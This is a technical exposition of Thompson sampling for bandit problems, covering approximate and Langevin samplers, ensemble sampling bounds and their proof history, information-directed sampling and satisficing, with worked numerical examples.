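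Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases for Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* that choosing an arm based on one generated reward can lead to linear Bayesian regret, even with two arms. In their example, one arm always pays 0, and the other has an unknown average and Gaussian noise. The agent can learn the average from data, but each generated reward still contains the noise. If the average is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the generated reward is negative at 16% of decisions even after the agent has learned the average, and the agent then chooses the arm that pays 0. In a simulation with two noisy arms and 100 decisions, averaging 100 generated rewards instead of using one reduced regret by up to 60%.

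Cai and colleagues prove that the sequence model's prediction loss on earlier data controls the Bayesian regret of their method. An ordinary next-outcome loss can serve this purpose because it measures joint prediction. The model predicts each outcome from the ones before it, and the log probabilities of these predictions add up to the log probability of the whole sequence. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the method to decisions that depend on a context. In its simulations, models trained on more data tended to have lower sequence loss and lower regret.

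### How a constant error causes linear regret

In Wen and colleagues' theorem, the prediction error adds regret in proportion to the horizon. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows that regret can grow linearly even if the sampler stays within a small fixed distance of the exact posterior at every decision, so the linear term is not just a weakness of the proof.

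A sampled model can mislead the agent in two ways. Let f be the true average reward, g the sampled one, x* the best action and x the action taken. Since x has the highest value under g,

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ [f(x*) − g(x*)] + [g(x) − f(x)].

The agent therefore loses reward only if the sampled model underrates the best action or overrates the chosen one. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) uses this inequality to explain why approximate samplers are harder to analyse. With an exact posterior, f(x*) and g(x) have the same average, so a proof only has to control the error at the chosen action, whereas with an approximate posterior it also has to control the error at the best action.

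Phan and colleagues construct one example in which an approximate sampler fails because it explores too much and another in which it fails because it explores too little. They measure error with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The divergence from the posterior to the sampler is large when the sampler misses plausible models, and the reverse divergence is large when the sampler proposes implausible ones.

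Suppose the data have made it practically certain that arm 1 is better than arm 2, but the sampler still favours arm 2 at 1% of decisions. The divergence from the posterior to the sampler is only about 0.01, and it stays there as the posterior becomes more certain. In general, a sampler within ε of the posterior by this measure can keep taking the worse arm at a fraction 1 − e^(−ε) of decisions indefinitely. If the arms differ by 0.1 in mean reward, a sampler with an ε of 0.01 can lose about 10 in total reward over 10,000 decisions, which is small but keeps growing at the same rate.

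The opposite failure can occur when a website compares its current page with a modified version. Suppose the effect of the modification is independent of how good the current page is, and the prior gives a 99% probability that the modification does harm. A sampler that leaves out the remaining 1% never shows the modified page. The divergence from the sampler to the posterior is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Visits to the current page provide no information about the modification, so neither the posterior probability of harm nor the divergence changes. If the modification would help, the site loses the whole benefit at every visit.

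### Samplers that are too wide or too narrow

Phan and colleagues simulated a less artificial case with two Gaussian arms, whose average rewards were 0.6 and 0.5. The prior favoured the wrong arm, with means of 0.1 for the better arm and 0.9 for the worse one, and standard deviations of 0.5. One sampler multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5, and another by 0.3. Over 100 decisions, both had higher regret than exact Thompson sampling.

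The narrow sampler mostly took the worse arm. Once the data show that this arm pays about 0.5, an exact draw for the better arm, if it is still untried, exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.21. The narrow sampler's draw exceeds 0.5 with probability only 0.004, so it has about a two-thirds chance of going 100 decisions without trying the better arm.

The wide sampler explores too much, but its regret does not keep growing linearly. The reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so after n pulls of an arm the wide sampler's draws have a standard deviation of about 0.9/√n. This spread shrinks as data accumulate, even though the divergence from the posterior to the sampler stays at about 2. A constant divergence therefore allows linear regret but does not imply it.

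### Occasional forced exploration

If the sampler explores too little, occasionally choosing an arm uniformly at random can correct this. Phan and colleagues prove that these random choices make regret grow more slowly than T, provided that the divergence from the sampler to the posterior stays below some constant, which can be large. The probability of a random choice must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that random choices never stop. A probability of 1/t at decision t works, and gives only about ten random choices in 10,000 decisions. The theorem also assumes that the posterior updates correctly, so that only the draw is approximate, and it places conditions on the prior and the rewards. Independent Gaussian arms with a common known noise variance satisfy these conditions.

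The random choices provide data on every arm, so the posterior becomes certain about which one is best. The limit on the divergence then forces the sampler to concentrate on that arm too. Suppose the sampler takes an inferior arm in 1% of decisions. The divergence is 0.06 when the posterior probability that this arm is best is one in 100,000, and 0.17 when it is one in ten billion. As that probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without bound, so it eventually exceeds any fixed limit and the sampler must take the inferior arm less often.

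This can take a very long time. With a limit of 1.5, the sampler could still choose the inferior arm in 1% of decisions until that arm's posterior probability of being best fell below 10⁻⁶⁷. The theorem guarantees only long-run behavior and gives no rate.

Forced exploration does not help a sampler that keeps choosing a worse arm after the data have shown which arm is better, because the posterior is already correct and the sampler distorts it. In simulations by Phan and colleagues, adding random choices lowered regret for the narrow sampler and for small ensembles, but not for the wide sampler.

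They also helped mean-field variational inference, a common method that approximates a correlated posterior with independent distributions. In the earlier example of a headline and a picture, this method would give each contribution a variance of 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the difference between them a variance of 1 instead of 2. The site would therefore be too confident about the difference, which it had not yet learned.

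### Fixed accuracy and a growing horizon

Wen and colleagues' positive theorem is compatible with Phan and colleagues' negative results because it also allows linear regret when ε is constant. For success-or-failure rewards, a sampler within ε of the posterior also makes joint predictions within ε of the exact ones, if both errors are measured by the divergence from the exact distribution to the approximate one. The theorem therefore covers the sampler that explores too much. With ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of up to 0.14 per decision, while the constructed sampler loses about 1% of the difference between the arms.

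The sampler that never shows the modified page fails the theorem's condition if τ is large. It gives zero probability to models with positive posterior probability, and this error becomes detectable in predictions over enough rounds. The divergence then grows without limit as τ increases.

Good performance over a long horizon therefore requires the prediction error to shrink. The proof by Wen and colleagues treats each decision separately, so the error can differ from one decision to the next. If the error at decision t is at most c/t, the total loss from prediction error is at most 2√(2cT), which grows no faster than the usual bound. The number of imaginary rounds would also have to grow.

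An approximate sampler can tolerate some constant errors, as the wide sampler shows. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that, for linear rewards, Thompson sampling keeps the growth rate of its regret bound even if the permitted error is a large constant, provided the approximation meets a stricter condition than a limit on one divergence.

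### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling, a guided random walk through a model's parameters, becomes more accurate with more steps, so a designer can make the error shrink as data accumulate. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* that a constant amount of computation per decision can be enough to do this.

The algorithm starts each run from the previous run's sample. After n rewards with noise of standard deviation σ, the posterior for an arm's average has a standard deviation of about σ/√n, while one more reward typically moves its mean by about σ/n. That move is a tenth of the posterior's standard deviation after 100 rewards and a hundredth after 10,000. The old sample is therefore already close to a draw from the new posterior, and a fixed number of steps keeps the error proportional to 1/√n. Each step needs only a fixed number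 of past rewards, chosen at random.

The resulting regret on any fixed problem grows with the logarithm of the horizon, as with exact Thompson sampling. The proof assumes that each arm has its own parameters, that its average reward is linear in them, and that the log densities are smooth and curve downwards, so each posterior has a single peak. *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves that Langevin sampling also matches the best regret bound for Thompson sampling when rewards are linear in features that change between decisions.

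The method of Mazumdar and colleagues still has to store past rewards. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from a Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, remove this requirement by taking one step per reward and then discarding the reward. For each arm, the algorithm keeps one estimate θₙ and updates it by

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + hₙ∇log p(yₙ | θₙ₋₁) + noise,

where yₙ is the arm's latest reward and the step size hₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To make a decision, the algorithm draws z from a standard Gaussian for each arm and uses θₙ + z/√(κn) as the sampled parameters. The constant κ sets the amount of exploration. Here too, z is an index.

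Under assumptions similar to those of Mazumdar and colleagues, the regret is at most of order √(KT ln T) and grows logarithmically on any fixed problem, but the constants are large. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the proof requires κ to be below 1/256, so the draws have a standard deviation at least 16 times that of the exact posterior. This is an extreme form of the wide sampler, which keeps the growth rate but raises the regret. With ten arms whose mean rewards differ by up to 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 100 million decisions.

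In their experiments, Wang and colleagues tuned the amount of noise, averaged each step over several recent rewards and pulled every arm a number of times at the start. On Gaussian arms that differed by 0.1, this version had lower regret after 10,000 decisions than a tuned version of exact Thompson sampling. With too few initial pulls, too few recent rewards per step or too little noise, regret could grow almost linearly. The proof doesn't cover the averaging or the narrower draws. None of these guarantees for Langevin sampling extends to neural networks, whose posteriors can have many peaks.

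## How many models an ensemble needs

Ensemble sampling keeps reusing the same M models, so an unlucky set can affect every later decision. A larger set is less likely to be unlucky.

### The chance of missing an arm

In the three-arm example, arm 3 has an 18% chance of being the best. If the gambler draws M models from the posterior once, the chance that none of them favours arm 3 is about 0.82^M, which is 0.14 for ten models and 0.003 for thirty. Exact Thompson sampling also has a 14% chance of avoiding arm 3 for ten decisions in a row, but it will almost certainly pull it within the next few dozen. An ensemble in which no model favours arm 3 collects no data on it, so the models' estimates for arm 3 don't change, and the gambler pulls arm 3 only if the estimates for arm 1 fall far enough.

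Always pulling arm 1 loses about 0.017 successes per decision on average, because arm 3 might be better. With ten models, the chance of this loss is 14%, so the expected loss over 10,000 decisions is about 23 successes. With thirty models, it is less than one. Arms that are less likely to be the best need more models. If an arm has a 1% chance of being the best, thirty models all miss it 74% of the time, and lowering that figure to 0.3% takes about 580 models. But missing such an arm usually loses few successes.

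These figures assume that the models are independent draws from the current posterior, which stops being true once they influence actions. After that, there is no known formula for the distribution of the ensemble's next action given the history, and the proofs for exact Thompson sampling no longer apply.

### The 2017 theorem and its error

Lu and Van Roy tried to avoid this problem by considering every possible sequence of actions. If a sequence is fixed in advance, the members are independent posterior draws. The share of members in which a given arm is best is then close to the posterior probability that the arm is best, and the chance of a large discrepancy shrinks exponentially with M. The ensemble's actions must form one of these sequences, so a proof can bound the chance of a large discrepancy by adding up the chances for all of them.

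The required M depends on the logarithm of the number of cases the ensemble must cover. With ten arms and 10,000 decisions, there are 10^10,000 sequences, but those that differ only in the order of their pulls lead to the same posterior and the same distribution of members, which leaves only about 10^40 cases. M therefore grows as K ln T (92 here, before constants) instead of T ln K (about 23,000).

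The resulting theorem requires

M ≥ (4K/ε²) ln(4KT/ε³).

The ensemble's regret is then supposed to exceed that of exact Thompson sampling by at most ε per decision, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst arms. For ten arms, 10,000 decisions and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 79,000 members, nearly eight times the number of decisions. To keep the total extra regret to order √T, ε must shrink as 1/√T, and M then grows in proportion to KT.

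*An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (Qin, Wen and colleagues, 2022) points out a mistake in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps compare the ensemble's choices with those Thompson sampling would make given the ensemble's history. The last step adds up the expected losses from Thompson sampling's choices and treats the total as the regret of Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling would have produced a different history.

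The three-arm example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose no member favours arm 3, so the ensemble keeps pulling arm 1. Given this history, Thompson sampling would pull arm 3 with probability 0.18, at an expected regret of about 0.05. Since the ensemble never collects data on arm 3, this expected regret stays the same at every decision and adds up to nearly 500 over 10,000 decisions. A real run of Thompson sampling would soon collect enough data on arm 3 to stop incurring this loss.

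Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, report that in an updated manuscript Lu and Van Roy confirmed the flaw. According to Qin and colleagues, the ensemble example in the 2019 paper by Phan and colleagues has the same flaw. The counting argument itself is sound, and later proofs use versions of it.

### A correct bound for Bayesian regret

Qin and colleagues avoid the mistake by comparing two sets of probabilities under the same history. One set contains the probabilities with which the ensemble takes each action, and the other contains the posterior probabilities that each action is best. They measure the difference by the Hellinger distance,

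√(Σₐ (√p̄ₐ − √pₐ)²),

where p̄ₐ is the ensemble's probability of taking action a and pₐ is the posterior probability that a is best. For arms 1 and 3, the posterior probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. If two of ten members favour arm 3, the distance is 0.03. If none does, it is 0.43.

For linear rewards with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, they prove that the Bayesian regret of any algorithm is at most the information bound for exact Thompson sampling plus a multiple of these distances, added up over all decisions. For an ensemble, this gives

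Bayesian regret(T) ≤ ι√(dT · Ent(A*)) + ηT√(K ln(6TM)/M),

where ι and η depend on the size of the rewards and the noise. The second term is the cost of using a finite ensemble, and it tends to zero as M grows.

The second term of the bound shrinks slowly as the number of models, M, grows. With ten arms, 10,000 decisions and 10,000 models, it still allows a loss of 0.14η per decision, and η is at least twice the standard deviation of the noise. To match the growth rate of exact Thompson sampling, M must be of order KT/d. For independent arms, K equals d, so that is about one model per decision, which removes the reason for using an ensemble. Qin and colleagues conjecture that the second term could depend on the number of features instead of the number of arms.

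### Ensembles that grow with the logarithm of the horizon

The next proofs bound regret on one fixed problem instead of comparing the ensemble with the posterior. They use optimistic models, whose highest predicted reward is at least the true best reward. If the algorithm picks an optimistic model with at least a fixed probability p at each decision, its regret is at most a multiple of 1/p times a standard bound of order √T. To make optimism likely enough, these proofs increase the members' noise by a factor of order √(d ln T), so the models are more spread out than the posterior.

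In 2023, Janz and colleagues proved that an ensemble of size of order d ln T is enough for regret of order (d ln T)^(5/2)·√T. The action set can be any closed set of feature vectors of length at most 1, even an infinite one. The algorithm is ordinary ensemble sampling, except that after picking a member it tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of that member's noise, so M members provide 2M models.

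In the proof, a direction is a weighted combination of the coefficients, such as the difference between the headline's and the picture's contributions in the earlier website example. Janz and colleagues show that the members' squared noise, averaged over members and scaled by the remaining uncertainty, stays above a fixed level in every direction. At least one member must therefore have enough noise in the direction that matters, and either that member or its mirror image is optimistic.

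This argument guarantees only one optimistic model among 2M, so the probability of picking one could be as low as 1/(2M). The resulting regret bound is about d times larger than the d^(3/2)√T bound known for Thompson sampling, where d is the number of features. The bound also gets worse as the ensemble grows, and Lee and Oh (2024), in *Improved Regret of Linear Ensemble Sampling*, object that it therefore cannot explain why large ensembles do well in practice. Janz and colleagues had already said that their analysis was probably loose in guaranteeing only one optimistic model, since a high average requires at least one high member but usually many members are high.

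Lee and Oh removed the extra factor for a fixed set of K arms, without needing the coin toss. Their proof requires optimism only about the truly best arm, so it does not have to control every direction. The relevant direction depends only on which arms the algorithm has pulled. For a fixed sequence of pulls, each member has at least a 15% chance of being optimistic, because a Gaussian number only has to exceed its mean by one standard deviation. In a large ensemble, the share of optimistic members is then very unlikely to fall below about 4%.

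A version of the 2017 counting argument extends this to all possible sequences. With an ensemble of order K ln T, the regret is of order d^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithms, and the bound no longer grows with M. But K can be far larger than d. For a shop with 1,000 products described by 20 features, this theorem requires 50 times as many members as the 2023 theorem, ignoring constants.

Lee and Oh also show that T members are always enough if the algorithm uses each member for just one decision. A member that has not yet chosen an action has not influenced the data, so its noise has the same distribution as freshly drawn noise. The method is then equivalent to perturbed-history exploration, which redraws all the noise and refits the model before every decision. A theorem that requires more than T members therefore has little practical use.

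In 2024, Li and colleagues obtained regret of order √T in linear problems for Ensemble++, using an ensemble size of order d ln T. But Ensemble++ mixes all its columns at each decision instead of picking one, so their result does not cover ordinary ensemble sampling.

### Why the number of features matters

In *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (February 2026), Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári combined the smaller ensemble with the better regret. They proved regret of order d^(3/2)√T with d ln T members, for finite or infinite sets of actions and without the coin toss.

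The proof shows that at least a tenth of the members have enough noise in every direction at every decision. In any one direction, a member's total noise is a sum of independent Gaussian steps, and the size of each step depends on the action just taken. The same sum can be obtained by reading a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose variance grows in proportion to time, at successive moments. The larger the step, the longer the wait before the next reading.

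All the members take the same actions, so their paths are read at the same times. The past affects only these times, and the paths are independent of one another. It therefore suffices to show that at least a tenth of M independent paths are high enough at every moment. This claim involves only the random paths, and it follows from standard results on Brownian motion.

Janz and colleagues also prove that an ensemble cannot be much smaller than the number of features, d. If the number of models M is at most d/2 and every feature vector of length at most 1 is available as an action, then on some problem the regret is at least T/4 at every horizon T, with probability at least one half.

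Each member starts as a random list of coefficients, and the action it predicts is best points in the same direction as that list. Data from an action change the models only along directions the ensemble has already used, so with four features and two members, the ensemble never leaves the plane spanned by its two starting lists. If the true coefficients point in a random direction, then in at least half of all cases this plane contains at most half of their squared length. In those cases, the best reward within the plane is at most √½, or about 0.71, compared with 1 for the best action overall, so the ensemble loses at least 0.29 per decision no matter how long it runs.

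### Refreshing the ensemble

Hwang and Oh (September 2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, nearly remove the ensemble size's dependence on the horizon. Their algorithm replaces the noise in all the members whenever the amount of data in some direction has grown by a set factor, such as two. These replacements become rare because the amount of data has to keep doubling. With ten features and 10,000 decisions, there are at most 37.

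In the February 2026 proof, the amount of data in a direction can grow by a factor of order T while the ensemble keeps the same noise. The proof therefore needs a very fine grid of directions, which accounts for much of the d ln T ensemble size. If the noise is refreshed often enough that the amount of data at most doubles between refreshes, a coarser grid is enough, and its size hardly depends on T. The number of refreshes grows with ln T, but only its logarithm affects the ensemble size. An ensemble of order d ln d + d ln ln T is then enough for the same regret as before.

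For K arms, the refreshed ensemble also has regret of order d√(T ln K), which is lower than d^(3/2)√T if K is well below e^d. Exact Thompson sampling already had such a bound, because with new noise at each decision, the error can be bounded for each arm separately. That argument fails for an ensemble because old noise has influenced which arms the algorithm pulled. Frequent refreshes limit how much this influence builds up. The arms can change between decisions, but not in response to what the algorithm does.

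The lower limit of d/2 members may not apply to a refreshed ensemble, because each refresh gives the members new directions.

The table compares the theorems for linear rewards. The ensemble sizes leave out constants and terms for the probability of failure, and the regret bounds leave out logarithms of T. For Lu and Van Roy, the table lists the ensemble size that would keep the extra regret to order √T.

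| Source | Actions | Ensemble size | Regret | Size for d = 20, K = 1,000, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy (2017) | K fixed arms | KT | Proof incorrect | 10,000,000 |
| Qin and colleagues (2022) | K fixed arms | KT/d | √(dT ln K), Bayesian | 500,000 |
| Janz and colleagues (2023) | Any bounded set | d ln T | d^(5/2)√T | 184 |
| Lee and Oh (2024) | K fixed arms | K ln T | d^(3/2)√T | 9,210 |
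| Janz and colleagues (2026) | Any bounded set | d ln T | d^(3/2)√T | 184 |
| Hwang and Oh (2026) | Any bounded set | d ln d + d ln ln T | d^(3/2)√T | 104 |
| Hwang and Oh (2026) | K arms | d ln d + d ln ln T | d√(T ln K) | 104 |

The theorems' constants are too large to guide the choice of ensemble size in practice, where thirty members have been enough in simulations. With ten features, 10,000 decisions and a 4% chance that the guarantee fails, the February 2026 theorem as stated requires about 276,000 members. Most of that comes from a simplification at the end of the proof, and the condition before that step requires only about 4,800. The corresponding condition for the refreshed ensemble requires about 4,000. With a million decisions, these two figures become about 5,900 and 4,040, so refreshing makes the required size almost independent of the number of decisions. For ten arms and 10,000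 decisions, the theorem by Lee and Oh requires about 31,000 members, more than one per decision.

Hwang and Oh dropped the constants in their experiment, which had 30 features and 10,000 decisions. Their refreshed ensemble had 178 members and took 0.18 seconds, while an ordinary one had 553 members and took 0.26 seconds. The two had similar regret. This comparison does not show how much of the reduction in size depends on refreshing, since an ordinary ensemble of 178 members might also have done well.

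### A random member or the maximum over members

An ensemble can also choose actions without randomness by scoring each action with the highest reward any member predicts for it and taking the action with the highest score. This is a form of upper-confidence-bound algorithm. It is easier to analyse because one optimistic member is enough, and the algorithm doesn't have to sample that member. Janz and colleagues noted in 2023 that their proof would immediately give regret of order d^(3/2)√T for this rule. They asked whether the rule was better or only easier to analyse.

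The 2026 result for a random member has the same growth rate, which suggests that the difference came from the analysis. Janz and colleagues add that taking the maximum could help by at most a factor of √(ln M), which is too little to matter at the ensemble sizes they consider.

Picking a random member takes less computation than taking the maximum over all members, because the algorithm has to find the best action under only one model. With a random member, the commuter with 184,756 routes would run one shortest-path search per trip. With the maximum over thirty members, she would run thirty and take the route with the lowest predicted time in any of them. The saving is small if there are only a few actions, and both rules have to update all the members after each reward.

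The two rules also explore differently. If the gambler draws ten models for the three arms, the highest estimate for arm 3 exceeds the highest estimate for arm 1 about 80% of the time. In those cases, a gambler using the maximum rule would pull arm 3 immediately and keep pulling it until the estimates fell. A gambler who follows a random member of the ensemble selects arm 3 with an average probability of 18%, the same as under exact Thompson sampling.

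### When exact sampling is available

Even with the best of these bounds, an ensemble only matches Thompson sampling on linear problems. Janz and colleagues conceded in 2023 that here, where exact draws are easy to compute, "ensemble sampling has no clear advantages". They regard linear problems as a test of whether the method is sound before people use it on models with no formula for exact draws.

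The 2026 paper by Janz and colleagues makes the same point about computation. Exact Thompson sampling takes about d² operations per decision if it updates its matrices incrementally. (Li and colleagues' figure of d³ applies if the covariance matrix is factorised from scratch each time.) With ordinary matrix multiplication, an ensemble takes about d² operations per member. Since it needs more than d/2 members to be safe in the worst case, an ensemble for a problem with 20 features would take at least ten times as much computation as exact sampling.

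Hwang and Oh are more positive, describing their runtimes as the first experimental evidence that ensembles can be an efficient alternative to Thompson sampling, even for linear rewards. But each refresh of their ensemble draws new noise using the square root of the exact data matrix. The refreshed members are then exact draws from a widened posterior, so anyone who can do this could also draw a new model at every decision. A neural network has no such matrix of manageable size, and refreshing its ensemble would probably mean retraining the members on stored data with new noise.

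### Nonlinear rewards

Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, prove regret bounds for two kinds of nonlinear reward, both with a fixed set of K arms. One is the generalised linear model, in which the average reward is a known increasing function of a weighted sum of features. Logistic regression, for example, turns the sum into a click probability. With this kind of reward, an ensemble of order min(K, d)·ln T models has regret of order d^(3/2)√T + d⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

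The d⁴ comes from a warm-up period in which the algorithm tries arms according to a fixed plan. This period has length of order d⁴(ln T)³. With 20 features and 10,000 decisions, that is about 125 million decisions, ignoring constant factors. The theorem is therefore informative only for few features or extremely long horizons. In an experiment of this size, Sun and colleagues used 500 warm-up decisions and ten ensemble members.

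With K arms and T rounds, an ensemble of K ln T neural networks provably achieves regret of order d̃^(3/2)√T. The effective dimension d̃ replaces the number of features and measures how many independent patterns of reward the network can easily learn across the arms. If the minimum ensemble size grew with the number of weights instead, ensembles of large networks would be impractical.

The proof requires extremely wide networks, which behave during training almost like linear models with fixed features. If the other settings stay fixed, the required width grows at least as fast as T^13, where T is the number of decisions. For 10,000 decisions, that is 10^52 units per layer, ignoring constant factors, while the networks in the experiments had 20.

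An ensemble of ten of these small networks had regret competitive with other neural exploration methods over 10,000 decisions on two simulated problems with 50 arms. However, the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the reward noise. The theorems require added noise that is larger than the reward noise by a factor that grows with the effective dimension. The good results therefore came from much less exploration than the theory assumes, so they do not confirm the theorem's ensemble size.

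All these ensemble sizes depend on the horizon, which a website may not know in advance. Sun and colleagues therefore restart the algorithm with a larger ensemble each time the total number of decisions has grown by a factor of about 2.6. This multiplies the regret bound by at most 3.3. For generalised linear models, the algorithm can keep its old data, which lowers the factor to 1.78. A neural ensemble has to start again because the required network width also changes.

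The neural bound is worse by a factor of √d̃ than the bounds for neural Thompson sampling and neural upper-confidence-bound algorithms. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra factor to the reuse of old noise and leave open whether an ensemble can avoid it. Hwang and Oh later removed the corresponding factor for linear rewards with a moderate number of arms, but only by refreshing the noise with the exact matrix.

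## Problems on which exact Thompson sampling does badly

Even with an exact posterior and a correct prior, Thompson sampling can lose far more reward than necessary. It takes only actions that might be the best, and it ignores how many decisions remain and how long new information will stay useful. It also explores when doing so yields no extra information, and it keeps collecting reward when only the final answer matters. Researchers have built examples that isolate each weakness and methods to address them.

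### An action that is never best

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes a problem with k ordinary actions and one extra action. One ordinary action, equally likely to be any of the k, always gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. If that action is number θ, the extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ). This is at most one half, so the extra action is never the best, but its reward reveals θ. For example, a reward of 0.05 means that θ is 10.

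Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, because that action is not the best under any model. Instead, it tries the ordinary actions and rules them out one at a time. With k = 100, it makes 49.5 mistakes on average and loses 1 on each. An agent that starts with the extra action loses about 0.97 on that decision and nothing afterwards.

The loss of 49.5 is consistent with the earlier regret bounds, which allow a loss of about 1,500 for 100 actions and 10,000 decisions. The actual loss grows in proportion to the number of actions but not with the number of decisions.

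Greedy choice happens to solve this problem. At the start, the extra action has an expected reward of 0.026, compared with 0.01 for each ordinary action, so greedy choice takes it first. If the extra action's rewards were a hundredth as large, it would reveal just as much, but greedy choice would ignore it too.

A more realistic example is a shop that shows a customer ten products at a time. The customer likes one of 100 product types, almost always picks a product of that type if one is shown, and leaves a review that shows whether the product suited them. If the shop knew the type, it would show ten products of that type, since having several suitable products to choose from is slightly better than having one. Thompson sampling therefore always shows ten products of the sampled type, and fails 49.5 times on average before finding the right one. Showing ten different untested types each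 time would reduce this average to 4.5.

In a third example, the learner must find the one useful ingredient among 1,024. It can test any equal-parts blend, and the reward is the useful ingredient's share of the blend. The best action is always a single ingredient, so Thompson sampling tests ingredients one by one and fails 511.5 times on average. Testing a blend of half the remaining candidates each time identifies the useful one in ten tests, with a total loss of about 9. Every blend of remaining candidates has the same expected reward, so testing half of them has no higher expected loss on that test than testing one.

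### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy propose information-directed sampling for such problems. Let Δ(a) be the expected regret of action a, and let g(a) be the expected reduction in entropy about which action is best. At each decision, the method chooses the selection probabilities π(a) that minimise

(Σₐ π(a)Δ(a))² / Σₐ π(a)g(a).

This is the information ratio from the regret proofs, used to choose actions. In the first example, the ratio is about 17.5 for an ordinary action and 0.21 for the extra action, so the method starts with the extra action.

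The method also makes the gambler with three arms explore less. If arm 1's success rate is assumed to be 0.6, pulling arm 1 gives no information and has an expected regret of 0.017. Pulling arm 3 has an expected regret of 0.188 and reduces the entropy by 0.031. The ratio is lowest when the gambler pulls arm 3 with probability 0.10, compared with 0.18 under Thompson sampling. The choice still has to be random, because a fixed rule that picked arm 1 could get stuck on it, as greedy choice does.

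A simpler method, the knowledge gradient, scores a trial by how much it is expected to improve the next greedy choice. It would never try arm 3 here, because a single success raises that arm's estimate only from 0.43 to 0.50, still below 0.60. Several successes in a row could change the choice, and the entropy measure assigns value to the first of them.

It also matters that g(a) measures information about the best action rather than the whole model. Suppose a shop can display all its products at once, which is always the best action because customers then find their favourite. A method that valued all information equally might hide the favourites to learn customers' second and third choices, which would lower the reward without improving any later decision.

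Given the same posterior, this method's information ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's, so the same upper bounds on regret apply. It is not guaranteed to have lower regret on every problem, because it looks only one decision ahead. In simulations with ten success-or-failure arms and 1,000 decisions, its average regret was 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling.

The main drawback is computing time. The method must calculate Δ(a) and g(a) for every action and then minimise the ratio. Russo and Van Roy prove that it never needs to randomise over more than two actions, so a program can check every pair, or 2,415 pairs with 70 arms. A decision took 0.011 seconds with ten arms and 0.19 seconds with 70, while Thompson sampling took less than 0.00003 seconds either way. If the time keeps growing with the square of the number of arms, 1,000 arms would take about 38 seconds per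 decision.

A version that needs less computation replaces g(a) with a variance estimated from sampled models. It groups the models by their best action, averages the predicted reward of a within each group, and computes the variance of these averages. This works with any sampler, including one that draws an index, and satisfies the same general regret bounds for ordinary and linear bandits. But it would start with an ordinary action instead of the revealing one. With k = 100, the variance is 0.0099 for an ordinary action and only 0.0034 for the revealing action, whose rewards are mostly tiny.

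### Too many arms for the time available

Suppose there are infinitely many arms, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals an arm's reward exactly. Some untried arm is almost certainly better than the best arm found so far, so Thompson sampling tries a new arm at every decision and earns 0.5 on average.

The same thing happens with a large finite number of arms. If a gambler has tried ten of 1,000 arms and the best of them gives a reward of 0.91, the probability that none of the others is better is 0.91⁹⁹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. Thompson sampling returns to the best arm so far with only this probability. A better arm almost certainly exists, but the next arm it tries will probably be worse.

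A gambler who instead settles for the first arm that pays at least 0.9 needs ten tries on average and then earns about 0.95 per decision. More generally, if the gambler accepts any arm that pays at least 1 − ε, the expected regret over T decisions is approximately

1/(2ε) + εT/2 − 1/2.

The first term is the regret from searching, and the second is the regret from settling for less than the best. Their sum is lowest when ε = 1/√T, so a longer horizon justifies a smaller ε.

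| Decisions | Regret of Thompson sampling | Regret with a threshold of 0.9 | Regret with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9.5 | 9.5 (threshold 0.90) |
| 1,000 | 500 | 54.5 | 31.1 (threshold 0.97) |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 504.5 | 99.5 (threshold 0.99) |

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) extends this idea to noisy rewards. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for settling for good enough. The paper's method, satisficing Thompson sampling, takes a tolerance D and makes each decision in three steps.

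1. Draw an average reward for every arm tried so far from its posterior.
2. Go through these arms in the order in which they were first tried, and pull the first one whose draw is within D of the highest possible average reward.
3. If no arm qualifies, pull a new one.

The fixed order keeps the gambler from switching between acceptable arms. With finitely many arms, the method draws a complete model and compares each arm with the best one in that model. When D = 0, it is ordinary Thompson sampling.

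Satisficing reduces how much the gambler has to learn. When all arms are equally promising, the entropy of the best arm's identity increases without limit as the number of arms grows. If one arm in ten is acceptable, the entropy of the first acceptable arm's identity is 3.25 nats, however many arms there are.

With noisy rewards and a uniform prior, the regret bound that Russo and Van Roy prove corresponds to growth of about T^(2/3). Their simulations, with D set to 3/√T, suggest that the true rate is √T, as in the version without noise. The designer has to choose D, and a poor choice can greatly increase losses. In the table, a threshold of 0.9 is ideal for 100 decisions but leads to five times the necessary loss over 10,000.

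A satisficing version of Thompson sampling can also learn from related actions. Russo and Van Roy simulated 400 advertisements whose rewards depended partly on two shared features and partly on the individual advertisement. Over 50 decisions, Thompson sampling earned an average reward of 0.67 per decision. A satisficing version that ignored the features earned 0.79, and one that used them earned 1.21.

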